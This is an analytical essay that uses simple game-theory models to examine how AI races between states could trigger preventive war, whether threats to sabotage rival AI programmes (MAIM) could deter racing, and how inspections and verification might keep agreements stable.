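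No government can be more than 90 percent sure that its rival will hold back, so those that need to be 95 percent sure will attack. The chance that a rival holds back is then at most 60 percent, so those that need to be 65 percent sure will attack too. That lowers the chance to at most 30 percent, and the last group attacks. Every government ends up attacking, though nine out of ten wanted peace. If the most nervous of the peaceful governments had needed to be only 85 percent sure, all the peaceful ones could have held back.

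### Destruction that deters and destruction that doesn't

Whether a more terrible war discourages a first strike depends on who suffers the extra damage:

| | A state strikes alone | Both strike | A state holds back and its rival strikes | Confidence needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original game** | −2 | −4 | −5 | 33% |
| **All losses double** | −4 | −8 | −10 | 33% |
| **Any war costs each side 10 more** | −12 | −14 | −15 | 8% |
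| **Only a state that waits loses 10 more** | −2 | −4 | −15 | 85% |

Damage that hits both sides in any war makes peace much easier to keep, because a state can avoid it by not starting a war. Retaliation works this way in Tan's nuclear standoff, and new biological weapons that neither side could contain would have the same effect. Damage that falls on the state that waits, such as a cyberattack that stops it from retaliating, makes peace harder to keep. Advanced AI might make both such weapons and such cyberattacks possible.

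### The security dilemma

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps starts from the political scientist Robert Jervis's work on the security dilemma, in which a step that one state takes to protect itself makes others feel less safe. The same dilemma can arise in the nuclear game. Suppose State 1 would lose 2 points by attacking a rival that holds back, and it builds a missile defence that cuts this loss to 0.5. State 1 may want only protection, but it will now hold back only if it is at least two-thirds sure that State 2 will too, instead of one-third. State 2 can work this out, so it has less reason to expect restraint, although its own forces have not changed.

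Kreps argues that a state that can't tell whether its rival's new capability is defensive will assume the worst and build up its own capabilities. This uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962. She expects AI to make the problem worse because its progress is hard to observe. The leading AI companies also have their own timetables, so a corporate decision could alarm a foreign government even if neither Washington nor Beijing intended it.

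Rendall and colleagues list the capabilities that worry analysts most, such as AI that could locate an adversary's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or an impenetrable missile defence. Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat these capabilities. But Rendall and colleagues point out that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. They also worry that a weaker state that was falling further behind might hand launch decisions to AI, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. Automation could make retaliation more certain, which should discourage an attack, but it would also leave less time to discover that an alarm was false.

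According to *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, an essay on the dangers of very fast AI progress, a technology that would let one state destroy another's nuclear forces could give some states a reason to start a war before anyone had built it. In the nuclear game, suppose the laggard would lose 10 points if the leader soon became able to disarm it. If the laggard could prevent this by attacking now and losing only 2 points, it is better off attacking when it thinks the chance of the leader gaining that ability is above 20 percent.

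The leader can follow the same reasoning. Once it believes the laggard is more than two-thirds likely to attack, its best choice is to attack first, even if it never meant to use the new technology. The laggard's motive is preventive and the leader's is preemptive, and each motive gives the other state more reason for fear.

### Adding wonder weapons and preemptive strikes

Root extends a one-shot prisoner's dilemma that ends in mutual sabotage by adding "wonder weapons" (destabilising weapons that arrive with an AGI breakthrough), then repeated play and the possibility of preemptive strikes. Each addition strengthens the incentive to compete and makes the rivalry less stable.

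Repeated play makes things worse. This is surprising because states that meet again can punish each other for cheating, which Abraham and colleagues found makes cooperation easier. A possible explanation is that a state that wins a wonder weapon may never face the punishment.

Suppose two states each get 3 points a year while they cooperate and 2 while they sabotage each other. A state that cheats by sabotaging a cooperating rival gets 4 points that year, but the two sabotage each other from then on. The cheater gains 1 point in the first year and loses 1 in every later year, so a state cooperates if it values each year at least half as much as the year before. If a year of cheating also brings a 20 percent chance of a weapon that secures 4 points a year for good, a state cooperates only if it values each year at least 63 percent as much as the year before. If the chance is 50 percent, it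 cheats no matter how much it values the future.

Root's last addition, cumulative risks such as the spread of dangerous AI to others, has the opposite effect and could support cooperation on nonproliferation. It's less clear that these risks would also discourage a first strike. They would if war made them worse, but not if a government believed, like the laggard in the bargaining example, that an attack would remove the danger.

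### When the laggard can see that it is losing

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) uses scenarios without payoffs, but it treats the decision to attack similarly. It assumes that countries fail to agree on a way to stop dangerous AI development. Once AI has automated the main bottlenecks in AI research, a state's power depends mostly on how good its best AI is at that research. The leader's best AI also improves itself fastest, so the lead keeps growing.

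The race can then end in three ways: one superpower permanently dominates the world; people lose control of the AI and possibly go extinct; or a laggard attacks the leader's programme and starts a war between major powers. Whether the laggard attacks depends on what it can see. If progress is easy to predict, or the leader fails to hide its programme, the laggard will recognise its last chance to avoid defeat. If the leader hides its progress well, the laggard may miss that chance.

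Middle powers can do little to change this. Some have nuclear weapons, but a threat to use them over AI would be vague, and they could not carry it out in small steps. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could withhold essential parts of the chip supply chain, though probably only until the superpowers built their own. A middle power may therefore ally with one superpower and hope that its ally wins, avoids war, keeps control of its AI and then respects the independence of its allies.

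The conclusion about secrecy is too simple, because a laggard knows that its rival could be hiding something. Suppose the laggard initially sees a 30 percent chance that the leader is close to a decisive advantage. If the leader is close, the laggard's intelligence services will find out 20 percent of the time if the programme is secret and 90 percent if it is open. If the leader isn't close, they find nothing.

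When they find nothing, the laggard's estimate falls only to 26 percent if the programme is secret, but to 4 percent if it is open. In the earlier example of a shift in power, a laggard with four periods ahead of it attacks if its estimate is above 60 percent, and one with ten periods ahead attacks if it is above about 18 percent. The chance of an attack is therefore:

| | Secret programme | Open programme |
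|---|---|---|
| **Laggard attacks above 60%** | 6% | 27% |
| **Laggard attacks above 18%** | 100% | 27% |

Secrecy is safer than openness if the laggard needs strong evidence before it will attack. If the laggard would attack on suspicion, secrecy is much more dangerous, and in most cases the leader it attacked would not be close to winning. When the leader's programme is open, the laggard attacks only if the leader really is close, but it usually finds out when that happens.

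### Three ways to race without a war

If ASI promises a decisive military advantage, as Katzke and Futerman assume, an American project would look like a threat to the survival of China and Russia. A full nuclear war would threaten their survival just as much, but they might hope that a limited attack on data centres and chip factories would stay limited. They could use cyberattacks, conventional missiles or even tactical nuclear weapons. Having non-nuclear options might make them more likely to attack, because they would expect a milder response.

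The risk of nuclear escalation an attacker would accept depends on how much the attack reduces the chance of defeat and how bad nuclear war would be compared with defeat. Suppose the leader has a 60 percent chance of gaining a decisive advantage if nobody interferes and a 10 percent chance after a limited attack. If nuclear war is as bad as defeat, the attack is worthwhile as long as the risk of nuclear escalation is below 50 percent. The limit falls to 25 percent if nuclear war is twice as bad as defeat, and to 5 percent if it is ten times as bad.

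Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over a rival's seemingly harmless activity. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that a government might take that risk again to avoid permanent inferiority.

Katzke and Futerman allow three exceptions, and they consider none of them a good basis for policy.

**Rivals may not understand what is at stake.** Katzke and Futerman reply that the United States would then have no reason to race, because its motive is supposed to be fear of a racing rival. This reply succeeds against the argument they are criticising, but a government could also race for wealth or dominance, and companies race against one another. A race could therefore happen while rivals don't understand the stakes, though their ignorance probably won't last. Dario Amodei has publicly called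 for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", and the LessWrong essayist notes that Xi Jinping has mentioned the risk of losing control of AI. Xi's remark shows concern about the technology, but not a belief that it would decide a war. But a rival that comes to believe late in the race that AI would decide a war will have few options left besides an attack.

Secrecy might not protect the leader from a first strike. Katzke and Futerman think China would notice a project near completion from its energy use, buildings, supply chains and the movements of researchers. Even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. IAPS thinks China would probably have time to notice and respond if the transition took months or years. It is harder to tell how close a large project is to success than to see that it exists, and a suspicious rival might not wait to find out. Tight security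 would also increase the first-strike advantage by concentrating the work in a few places, where one attack could destroy more of it.

Secrecy creates a further dilemma for the leader. If it protects its research from spies, its rivals may attack because they can't keep up. If it doesn't, it may be safer from attack, but its rivals can keep up and its lead disappears.

The race may be so close that the rival expects to win it, in which case war would put a good chance of victory at risk. Katzke and Futerman object that competitors in such a close race would have to put almost everything into speed, leaving no margin for safety.

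A close race might not prevent an attack. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, suppose enmity is 0.5 and an attack that stops both programmes is worth 0.2 to the laggard. With a capability gap of 0.3, the laggard expects 0.3 from the race and has no reason to attack. With a gap of 0.1, the leader cuts its safety to 0.2 to stay ahead, which creates an 80 percent chance of disaster. The laggard then expects only 0.1 from the race, so it attacks. The more capable team always wins in that model, so a close race gives the laggard no hope of victory. If luck matters more, a close race does give it some hope, but that hope must outweigh the greater danger of disaster to prevent an attack. The laggard's restraint may also end as soon as one side pulls ahead.

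### Would a faster race be safer?

Kreps favours fast and visible progress because it would give governments less time to misjudge one another. She thinks states would need to disclose only some information, perhaps test results, the size of their computing clusters and some details about new models.

AGI could then help prevent crises. A government might use it to estimate how a rival would respond to sanctions or a blockade. States could keep their own systems but agree on common formats for the inputs and results, and if their forecasts were similar, they would be less likely to misread each other. Kreps acknowledges that the systems could be wrong and that governments might trust them too much. She also recognises that transparency can itself be a prisoner's dilemma, since a state that is open about its progress may be at a disadvantage if its rival is not.

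Her proposal combines speed with visibility, which need separate justifications. Visibility reassures a nervous rival that has nothing to fear, but it can provoke an attack from one that does. Speed shortens the dangerous period but may also make each year more dangerous. With a 1 percent risk of war each year, the total risk over ten years is just under 10 percent. If faster development halves the period and raises the annual risk to 1.5 percent, the total falls to about 7 percent. If the annual risk rises to 2.5 percent over the same five years, the total is about 12 percent.

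In another chapter of the same collection, Miles Brundage argues that the pace itself is the problem, because competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security. Part of the disagreement is about timing. Kreps assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expected computers to do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If Brundage is right, a faster race could shorten the wait only slightly and would mainly add to the danger.

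Other researchers share Kreps's concern about uncertainty but not her solution. In RAND's podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), David Frelinger says that because the race is about expectations, countries may misunderstand each other and frighten themselves. Frelinger and Mueller propose making the AI ecosystem more resilient and preparing to counter a rival's new military capabilities, rather than speeding up or slowing down.

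Resilience could reduce the reciprocal fear of attack at any speed. In the version of the nuclear game where each state loses 2 points if both strike, a state needs to be 60 percent sure that its rival will hold back before it will do the same. If sturdier forces and backup systems cut what a state loses when it holds back and is attacked from 5 points to 3, it would need to be only one-third sure. But better defences could also make attacking less damaging for the state that has them, as State 1's missile defence did, so their effect depends on whether they protect a state's ability to recover or shield it from retaliation.

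## Can the threat of sabotage hold a rival back?

A laggard that is ready to attack may not have to, because a leader that expects an attack and would rather pause than suffer one will pause. Deterrence means persuading a rival not to do something by making it expect to lose more than it would gain.

### When a threat is credible

In the earlier tables, both states chose at the same time. A deterrence game is played in sequence. The leader decides whether to pause or race. If it races, the laggard decides whether to accept defeat or attack the leader's AI programme, which starts a war. Take these invented payoffs:

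- If the leader pauses, each side gets 50.
- If the leader races and the laggard accepts defeat, the leader gets 95 and the laggard 5.
- If the leader races and the laggard attacks, the leader gets 60 − *k* and the laggard 40 − *k*, where *k* is the cost of the war to each side.

A threat is credible if the state making it would want to carry it out when the time came. Once the leader is racing, the laggard gets 5 if it does nothing and 40 − *k* if it sabotages, so its threat is credible only if *k* is below 35. The leader gets 50 if it holds back and 60 − *k* if it races and is sabotaged, so a credible threat deters it only if *k* is above 10.

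| Cost of war (*k*) | Laggard's payoff if it attacks | Leader's payoff if it races | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **5** | 35 | 55 | The leader races and war follows |
| **20** | 20 | 40 | The leader pauses |
| **40** | 0 | 95 | The leader races and the laggard gives in |

The laggard's threat is effective only if war would destroy enough to deter the leader, but not so much that the laggard would be unwilling to attack. In the last row, the laggard would be unwilling to attack, but it could still announce that it will. If the leader believed this, it would pause, because war would leave it with only 20. Neither state could then gain by changing its plan alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium, but it depends on a bluff. Game theorists rule out such equilibria by solving the game backwards, starting with the last decision.

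If war damages the two sides by different amounts, the threat can hold the leader back only if the damage is below 35 for the laggard and above 10 for the leader. The laggard would therefore want a weapon that hurts the leader a lot and itself very little, which is why sabotage is attractive.

The threat's credibility also depends on how bad defeat is for the laggard. If the laggard expects 25 points from losing the race instead of 5, it will attack only if *k* is below 15.

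### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the threat of sabotage could restrain an AI race much as mutual assured destruction restrained nuclear powers during the Cold War. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that tried to gain dominance through superintelligence would expect its rivals to disable the project, by means ranging from covert interference to missile strikes.

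IAPS separates the proposal's forecast that great powers will hold each other back in this way from its recommendation that they make the arrangement stable because it is the safest likely path to superintelligence.

The forecast varies in strength. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wrote that states were already approaching this condition, while TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* says they "may soon enter" it. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), challenges the stronger version by asking why nobody has yet seen threats or sabotage, apart from export controls.

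The recommendation depends on each side being able to see and disable the other's projects. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) propose talks about which projects would provoke an attack, an agreed ladder of responses from mild to severe, and inspections. States would also avoid protecting their projects in ways that rivals might see as a drastic escalation.

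Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, point out that security has to fall within a narrow range, strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let rival governments watch and sabotage. They think both conditions probably hold as long as training the best models takes many thousands of advanced chips, but that this could change.

MAIM is only loosely analogous to nuclear deterrence, because nuclear retaliation punishes an attack that has already happened, whereas MAIM stops a project before it is finished. The laggard has to act early because, as Tan notes, the loser of an AGI race has no credible second strike. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND objects that MAIM reverses Cold War logic. Peace then depended on neither side being able to strike first and get away with it, while MAIM requires both sides to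 be constantly ready to strike.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference and compare MAIM to US action against Iran's nuclear programme. That case shows that states do attack programmes they fear, but it is weaker evidence that they would attack a nuclear power, or that the threat of attack would make one stop its programme.

### What sabotage has to achieve

The RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr make the more basic objection that a state loses about as much by halting its AI programme as by having a rival destroy it, so it might as well continue and risk sabotage.

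A variation on the example shows when the threat of sabotage can hold a rival back. Suppose the laggard responds to a race with sabotage instead of war. With probability *s*, the sabotage succeeds and restores the 50–50 balance. If it fails, the leader still gets 95 and the laggard 5. The attempt lowers the laggard's payoff by *a*, mainly through retaliation, and the leader's by *b*, through damage beyond the lost lead.

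By racing, the leader expects 50 + 45(1 − *s*) − *b*. It pauses if

*b* > 45(1 − *s*)

By attempting sabotage, the laggard expects 5 + 45*s* − *a*, compared with 5 if it accepts defeat. Its threat is credible if

*a* < 45*s*

| Chance that sabotage works (*s*) | Most the laggard would pay (*a*) | Least the leader must lose (*b*) |
|---|---|---|
| **100%** | 45 | 0 |
| **80%** | 36 | 9 |
| **50%** | 22.5 | 22.5 |
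| **20%** | 9 | 36 |

The RAND objection is the case where *b* is zero. Even if sabotage is certain to work, the leader then gets 50 whether it races or pauses, and any chance that sabotage fails makes racing the better choice.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even against a determined racer. The racer would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research, and by persisting it would show its rivals what it intended. Protection adds to *b* but also lowers *s*. Suppose sabotage works 80 percent of the time and costs the leader 12 points, which is enough to make the leader pause. If protection costs another 10 points, the leader will buy it and race only if it cuts the chance of successful sabotage below about 51 percent. Hendrycks and Khoja's argument therefore fails if the leader can build good defences.

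Following deterrence theory, MIRI distinguishes deterrence by denial from deterrence by punishment. Denial convinces a rival that its project will fail (a high *s* in the example). Punishment convinces it that it will suffer too much harm even if the project succeeds (a high *b*). MIRI doubts that sabotage could keep a state from building superintelligence. Developers would probably notice interference and return to an earlier version of the model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. If sabotage merely causes delays, a laggard would have to threaten punishment, perhaps by attacking targets unrelated to AI, and that is much more likely to start a war.

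Analysts disagree about how vulnerable the programmes are. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that the most advanced projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. They add that most laboratories have lax security, and that a powerful state could block the supply of chips for months or years. These claims are compatible if a laggard needs to stop only one leading project, but they conflict if the leader can move its work to the hundreds of remaining sites.

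The chance of success may also fall over time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that algorithms and chips will keep improving even if states threaten the largest data centres, until developers no longer need such large sites to go beyond today's frontier. Deterrence could then slow AI development but not stop it for good. They still think the extra time could be valuable for safety research. Hendrycks and Khoja also see MAIM as a way to get through the years until states can agree on something easier to verify.

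### Where to draw the line

A threat of sabotage needs a trigger, and Hendrycks and Khoja suggest an "intelligence recursion", their term for recursive self-improvement by a huge fleet of AI systems without human help. MIRI considers this about the latest possible point to react. But an earlier line is hard to draw, because a model that gets better at programming in general also gets better at AI research, and developers can't always predict what a new model will be able to do.

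The leader could also advance in steps too small to justify an attack. In the example, suppose the race consists of ten steps, each of which moves 4.5 points from the laggard to the leader. Sabotage works 80 percent of the time, and the laggard loses 9 points by attempting it. If the laggard judges each step separately, it will never attack, because it would lose 9 points to save at most 4.5. But if one successful attack would stop all the remaining steps, the threat is credible as long as at least three remain. The problem is therefore worst for a laggard that doesn't look ahead, or one whose attack would only delay the next step.

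Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a red line doesn't have to be precise to deter a rival. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. The generals have never said exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, yet no cyberattack has taken down the US power grid.

A vague threat works best when carrying it out would be terrible for the rival. Let *r* be the leader's estimate of the chance that the laggard will attack. With a war cost of 20, the leader expects 40*r* + 95(1 − *r*) from racing, so it pauses only if *r* is above 82 percent. If the attack would leave the leader with −100 instead of 40, it pauses once *r* is above 23 percent. A nuclear response is more like the second case. Sabotage that mainly sets back a programme is closer to the first, so the leader would have to be fairly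 sure that the laggard would attack before it paused.

MIRI would prefer to draw the line earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. This line would be easier to monitor, but states would have to give up some of the benefits of AI. If that reduced the value of a pause from 50 points to 40 for each side, the war cost in the original example would have to be more than 20 points, instead of 10, for deterrence to work.

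### Seeing the danger in time

The models so far assume that the laggard always knows what the leader is doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that a state could miss a real breakthrough, or mistake normal activity for a threat and attack without cause.

Suppose the laggard thinks the leader is racing with probability *p*. Sabotage gains it 45*s* − *a* if it is right, and it loses *a* if the leader was actually pausing. It should attack if

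*p* > *a* / (45*s*)

If both attacks have an 80 percent chance of success, a missile strike that lowers the laggard's own payoff by 27 points makes sense only if the laggard is at least 75 percent sure, while covert sabotage that lowers it by 3.6 points makes sense at just 10 percent. A state can therefore easily make a credible threat of sabotage that would do it little harm, but it will also use such sabotage on weak evidence.

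Deterrence also weakens when the laggard can miss a race or mistake a pause for one, because both errors make racing more attractive relative to pausing. Suppose sabotage works 80 percent of the time and does 20 points of damage to the leader. If the laggard always knows what the leader is doing, the leader gets 50 by pausing and 39 by racing. If the laggard notices only 70 percent of races and wrongly sabotages 30 percent of pauses, the leader gets 44 by pausing and about 56 by racing.

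Mazarr fears that each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia". The leading state might also reach superintelligence before anyone attacked it, and could then prevent the attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave rivals time to act. MIRI cites people who think it could be too short for a rival to notice and respond. Nobody has observed such a process from start to finish, so this dispute may be the hardest to settle in advance.

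Inspections would help, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand them. MIRI objects that this is circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish what it can't see. A state could avoid this problem by threatening targets that have no clear connection with dangerous AI, but that would be closer to blackmail.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would cause conflict in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. This is a good answer to the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it doesn't support the claim that the threat of sabotage would hold a leader back, because deterrence depends on the leader expecting its rival to notice its progress.

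### When the threat to sabotage can itself be deterred

In the example, fear of escalation raises *a*, the laggard's cost of attempting sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war. As in the earlier example of a limited attack, the worse they expect nuclear war to be compared with defeat, the less risk of it they will accept.

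Hendrycks and Khoja use the same American policy to show that vague threats work. But if the policy deters attacks on the power grid, it should also help to deter attacks on American data centres. They would need to explain why China would fear nuclear retaliation for attacking the grid but not for attacking data centres. One possible answer is that China would have much more to lose by doing nothing about superintelligence than by leaving the power grid alone.

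Another answer is that the victim might not know whom to blame. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller considers how a state could protect its AI programme from attack by hardening or hiding it, threatening retaliation, or reassuring its rival, for example by sharing technology. Because covert sabotage is hard to trace, threatening retaliation does little to deter it. This makes the leader's programme harder to protect, but it also lowers *a* and so makes the laggard's threat of sabotage more credible. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the risk of sabotage can discourage a project even if nobody could trace the attack.

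Reassurance also weakens the threat, and it leaves the laggard better off. If the leader could guarantee the laggard 30 points after winning the race, the laggard in the original example would attack only if the war cost less than 10 points. At that cost the leader would race anyway, so no level of *k* would make it pause. The leader would still have to make a promise that it couldn't easily break after winning.

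Hendrycks and Khoja propose limiting escalation by starting with mild measures and increasing them gradually. This lets the laggard show that it is serious before it does anything irreversible, and gives the leader a chance to back down. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the milder measures would remain available. If the leader used AI to find its security flaws and watch for intruders, covert methods might stop working, leaving the laggard only missiles. It might then fire at a data centre, wrongly believing that the leader was training its best model there. Every important decision-maker would also need to understand the arrangement, and in a crisis there may always be someone who doesn't.

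Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not reject deterrence, because racing also makes nuclear war more likely and they can't tell whether racing or deterrence raises the risk more. Barnett and Scher rate the danger of war as high both under mutual sabotage and under an American project to win the race. They rate the danger of losing control of AI as middling under mutual sabotage and high under the American project.

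If sabotage requires few resources from either side and rarely works, both sides may keep racing while damaging each other's programmes, as in Root's first game.

### How likely is it to work?

IAPS divides the forecast into three premises and gives rough probabilities for each. It treats the United States as the leader and China as the laggard:

| Premise | Probability | What it corresponds to in the example |
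|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence | 70% | The laggard's low payoff from defeat |
| China then attacks, and delays American AI by at least six months | 60% | The laggard prefers attacking to accepting defeat, and the attack has some effect |
| The United States backs down instead of risking a world war | 60% | The leader prefers a pause to a longer conflict |

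Each probability assumes that the premises above it are true. Multiplying them gives about 25 percent. Raising each by 10 points would give 39 percent, and lowering each by 10 points would give 15 percent. The probabilities are one analyst's judgements, but they show that the forecast can fail even if every step is more likely than not.

The second premise covers only attacks that happen. When deterrence works perfectly, the leader never races and nobody attacks, as in the middle row of the first table. IAPS recognises that the United States might choose not to race visibly if it expected China to attack and Washington to give in, but the 25 percent figure doesn't clearly include that possibility, so it may be somewhat too low.

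Mazarr mainly disputes the first premise, arguing that superintelligence will come through many small steps and reach some fields long before others, so no single moment will give one country absolute dominance. A country that was behind and believed this would have little reason to attack. Wildeford and Delaney add that China might steal the leading models and so never fall far behind. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that once AI research is fully automated, even a small lead could grow very quickly. Deterrence depends on which of these accounts the governments believe. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts do not currently see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching, which suggests that the threat of sabotage is not yet in force.

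People who agree about how deterrence works can still disagree about whether to support MAIM. IAPS compares a nuclear war that grows out of sabotage, a negotiated slowdown, and an American victory in the race. Suppose a future that the United States dominates is worth 100 to someone, a future it shares with China is worth 80, and nuclear war or a loss of control over AI is worth 0. If racing has a 70 percent chance of producing AI that people can control, and a joint slowdown has a 90 percent chance, racing is worth 70 and the slowdown 72. If MAIM leads to the slowdown, it is then better than racing only if it adds less than about a 3 percent risk of nuclear war. If racing has only a 50 percent chance of producing AI that people can control, MAIM is better as long as the added risk is below about 31 percent.

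Someone who favours MAIM would advise governments to build data centres in remote places, so that sabotage kills fewer people and is less likely to escalate, and not to protect them against the most capable states. Someone who favours an American victory would instead advise hardening the data centres, spreading training across many sites and promising severe retaliation. In either case, IAPS recommends research on AI safety and on ways to verify agreements.

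## What makes restraint and agreements hold

Fear of sabotage restrains a leading state only while its rivals can still sabotage its programme. Several models include other possible sources of restraint: the prospect of an endless race, inspections, promises that a state would lose too much by breaking, or a share in the winner's gains. Some of these change what a state gains by racing, while others change what it knows about its rival or what it is able to do. They also differ in whether they would still work after one side had gained a decisive strategic advantage, when the other side would need them most.

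### The threat of a permanent race

Abraham and colleagues find that cooperation is easier when the two countries play their game repeatedly, unless both know which round is the last. Neither country can later punish cheating in that round, so both cheat, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier round in turn.

AGI ends the game, but at an uncertain date. Let *h* be the chance that it arrives in any one round. If it arrives, the countries get the payoffs of the one-shot game. If it doesn't, each collects an interim return from ordinary progress in AI, and they choose again. Suppose each country pauses until the other races, then races in every later round.

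This first calculation leaves out the interim returns. A country that breaks the pause improves its chance of winning, which is worth *T*, but only if AGI arrives in that same round, before its rival responds. Its expected gain is therefore *hT*. Breaking the pause also turns the rest of the game into a race, so the country will bear the shared cost *c* whenever AGI arrives. The pause holds if *c* is greater than *hT*.

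When *T* is 20 and *c* is 10, both countries race in the one-shot game, but in the repeated game the threat keeps them both at a pause as long as *h* is below 50 percent. A round is the time a country needs to notice cheating and respond, so a quicker response lowers *h* and makes the pause easier to keep.

Interim returns complicate this. Let *C* be each country's return per round if both pause, *D* its return if both race, and *F* the return of a country that races alone. The pause then holds if

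*c* + ((1 − *h*)/*h*) × (*C* − *D*) > *hT* + (1 − *h*) × (*F* − *D*)

The fraction (1 − *h*)/*h* is the expected number of rounds that pass without AGI. Each of them adds the difference between pausing together and racing together. The last term is the extra return that a cheat earns in the round before its rival responds. If a lone racer earns 4 points, the threat works in these cases:

| Interim returns | *c* = 2 | *c* = 10 |
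|---|---|---|
| **None** | *h* below 10% | *h* below 50% |
| **3 if both pause, 2 if both race** | *h* below 21% | *h* below 50% |
| **2 if both pause, 3 if both race** | never | *h* between 13% and 39% |

Countries might earn less by racing than by pausing if racing wastes money or causes accidents that turn the public against AI. It seems at least as likely that they would earn more, because faster progress could bring better products and weapons. In that case the pause fails when AGI is far off as well as when it is close. With *h* at 5 percent, the countries expect 19 more rounds without AGI. Pausing loses them a point in each round, or 19 points in total, which is more than the 10 points they would save.

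Abraham and colleagues keep *h* constant, though they acknowledge that it may rise as knowledge accumulates. A foreseeable rise can make a pause fail before the rise happens. Suppose there are no interim returns, *c* is 10, and both countries know that *h* will pass 50 percent in a certain year and stay above it. Both will race from that year on. In the round before, restraint can't prevent the later race and cheating brings an expected gain of *h* × (20 − 10), so both race then too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so the pause fails from the start. It survives if *c* is above 20, because a mutual pause is then stable even in a single round. Uncertainty about when *h* will rise may also help a pause hold.

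The threat also depends on detecting cheating. *Who's Driving?* (Young, 2025) proposes a consortium of AI developers, including states, with random audits that catch a cheater 80 percent of the time. The paper's proof that cooperation can last uses a theorem for games in which all players can see what the others do, so it doesn't show how much the audits' 20 percent failure rate matters.

In the earlier game of repeated sabotage, where a rival always notices cheating within a year, a state cooperates if it values each year at least half as much as the year before. If the rival notices with probability *d* each year, that minimum becomes 1/(1 + *d*). If annual audits of every state catch cheating 80 percent of the time, it is 56 percent. If inspectors visit each state only one year in four, *d* falls to 20 percent and the minimum rises to 83 percent, so the frequency of audits matters more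 here than their accuracy.

Young proposes punishing a violation automatically within 72 hours. The violator would lose access to a shared pool of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) and face restrictions on its computing power. Automatic punishment avoids long political arguments, but it hurts a laggard much more than a leader, because the leader has less to learn from the pool.

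This kind of restraint works by changing a state's future payoffs, whatever the punishment is. It can keep states from starting a race, but it doesn't protect the loser afterwards, because nobody could punish a winner with a decisive advantage.

### How quickly inspectors must catch a cheat

Verification changes what states know, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* presents it as a way for them to coordinate despite deep distrust, though the 2025 report assumes that they already have the political will. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes keeping such agreements stable by fitting AI chips with a tamper-resistant processor that can prove to other governments what the chip has been doing, or block uses that an agreement forbids.

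The model sets the value of keeping the agreement at 1 for each state. Winning a race is worth *U*, and both defeat and catastrophe are worth 0. If one state cheats, the agreement collapses and both race. The race ends in catastrophe with probability *q*, and otherwise the state that cheated first wins with probability *w*. Cheating doesn't pay if

*U* × (1 − *q*) × *w* < 1

When *U* is 1.5 and *q* is 10 percent, the agreement is stable as long as the first side to cheat has less than a 74 percent chance of winning.

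The paper adds that cooperation is stable for any value of *w* once *q* exceeds 1/*U*, but its own formula gives a threshold of 1 − 1/*U*. The two agree only when *U* is 2. When *U* is 1.5, the correct threshold is 33 percent rather than 67, so cooperation is easier than the paper claims. When *U* is 4, the correct threshold is 75 percent rather than 25, so cooperation is much harder.

Fast detection works by lowering *w*. If rivals notice at once, the race starts almost level and *w* is close to 50 percent. Suppose that each month of undetected cheating adds 4 percentage points. With *q* at 10 percent, cheating is worth:

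| Time until detection | Cheat's chance of winning | Payoff if *U* = 1.5 | Payoff if *U* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Immediate** | 50% | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| **3 months** | 62% | 0.84 | 1.12 |
| **6 months** | 74% | 0.999 | 1.33 |
| **9 months** | 86% | 1.16 | 1.55 |

If keeping the agreement is worth 1, inspectors have six months to catch a cheat when victory is worth 1.5, but only about six weeks when it is worth 2. If victory is worth more than about 2.2, even immediate detection isn't enough, because an even race would be better than the agreement and a state would have no need to hide that it was racing.

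How soon inspectors notice a violation depends on what kind it is. The paper suggests thoroughly testing one in every thousand new chips. This would have a 63 percent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 tampered chips and a more than 99 percent chance of catching a batch of 5,000, but a less than 10 percent chance of catching a batch of 100. Testing is therefore a good defence against a large secret training run, which needs many chips, but a weaker one against the theft of a finished model, which may take only a single compromised device.

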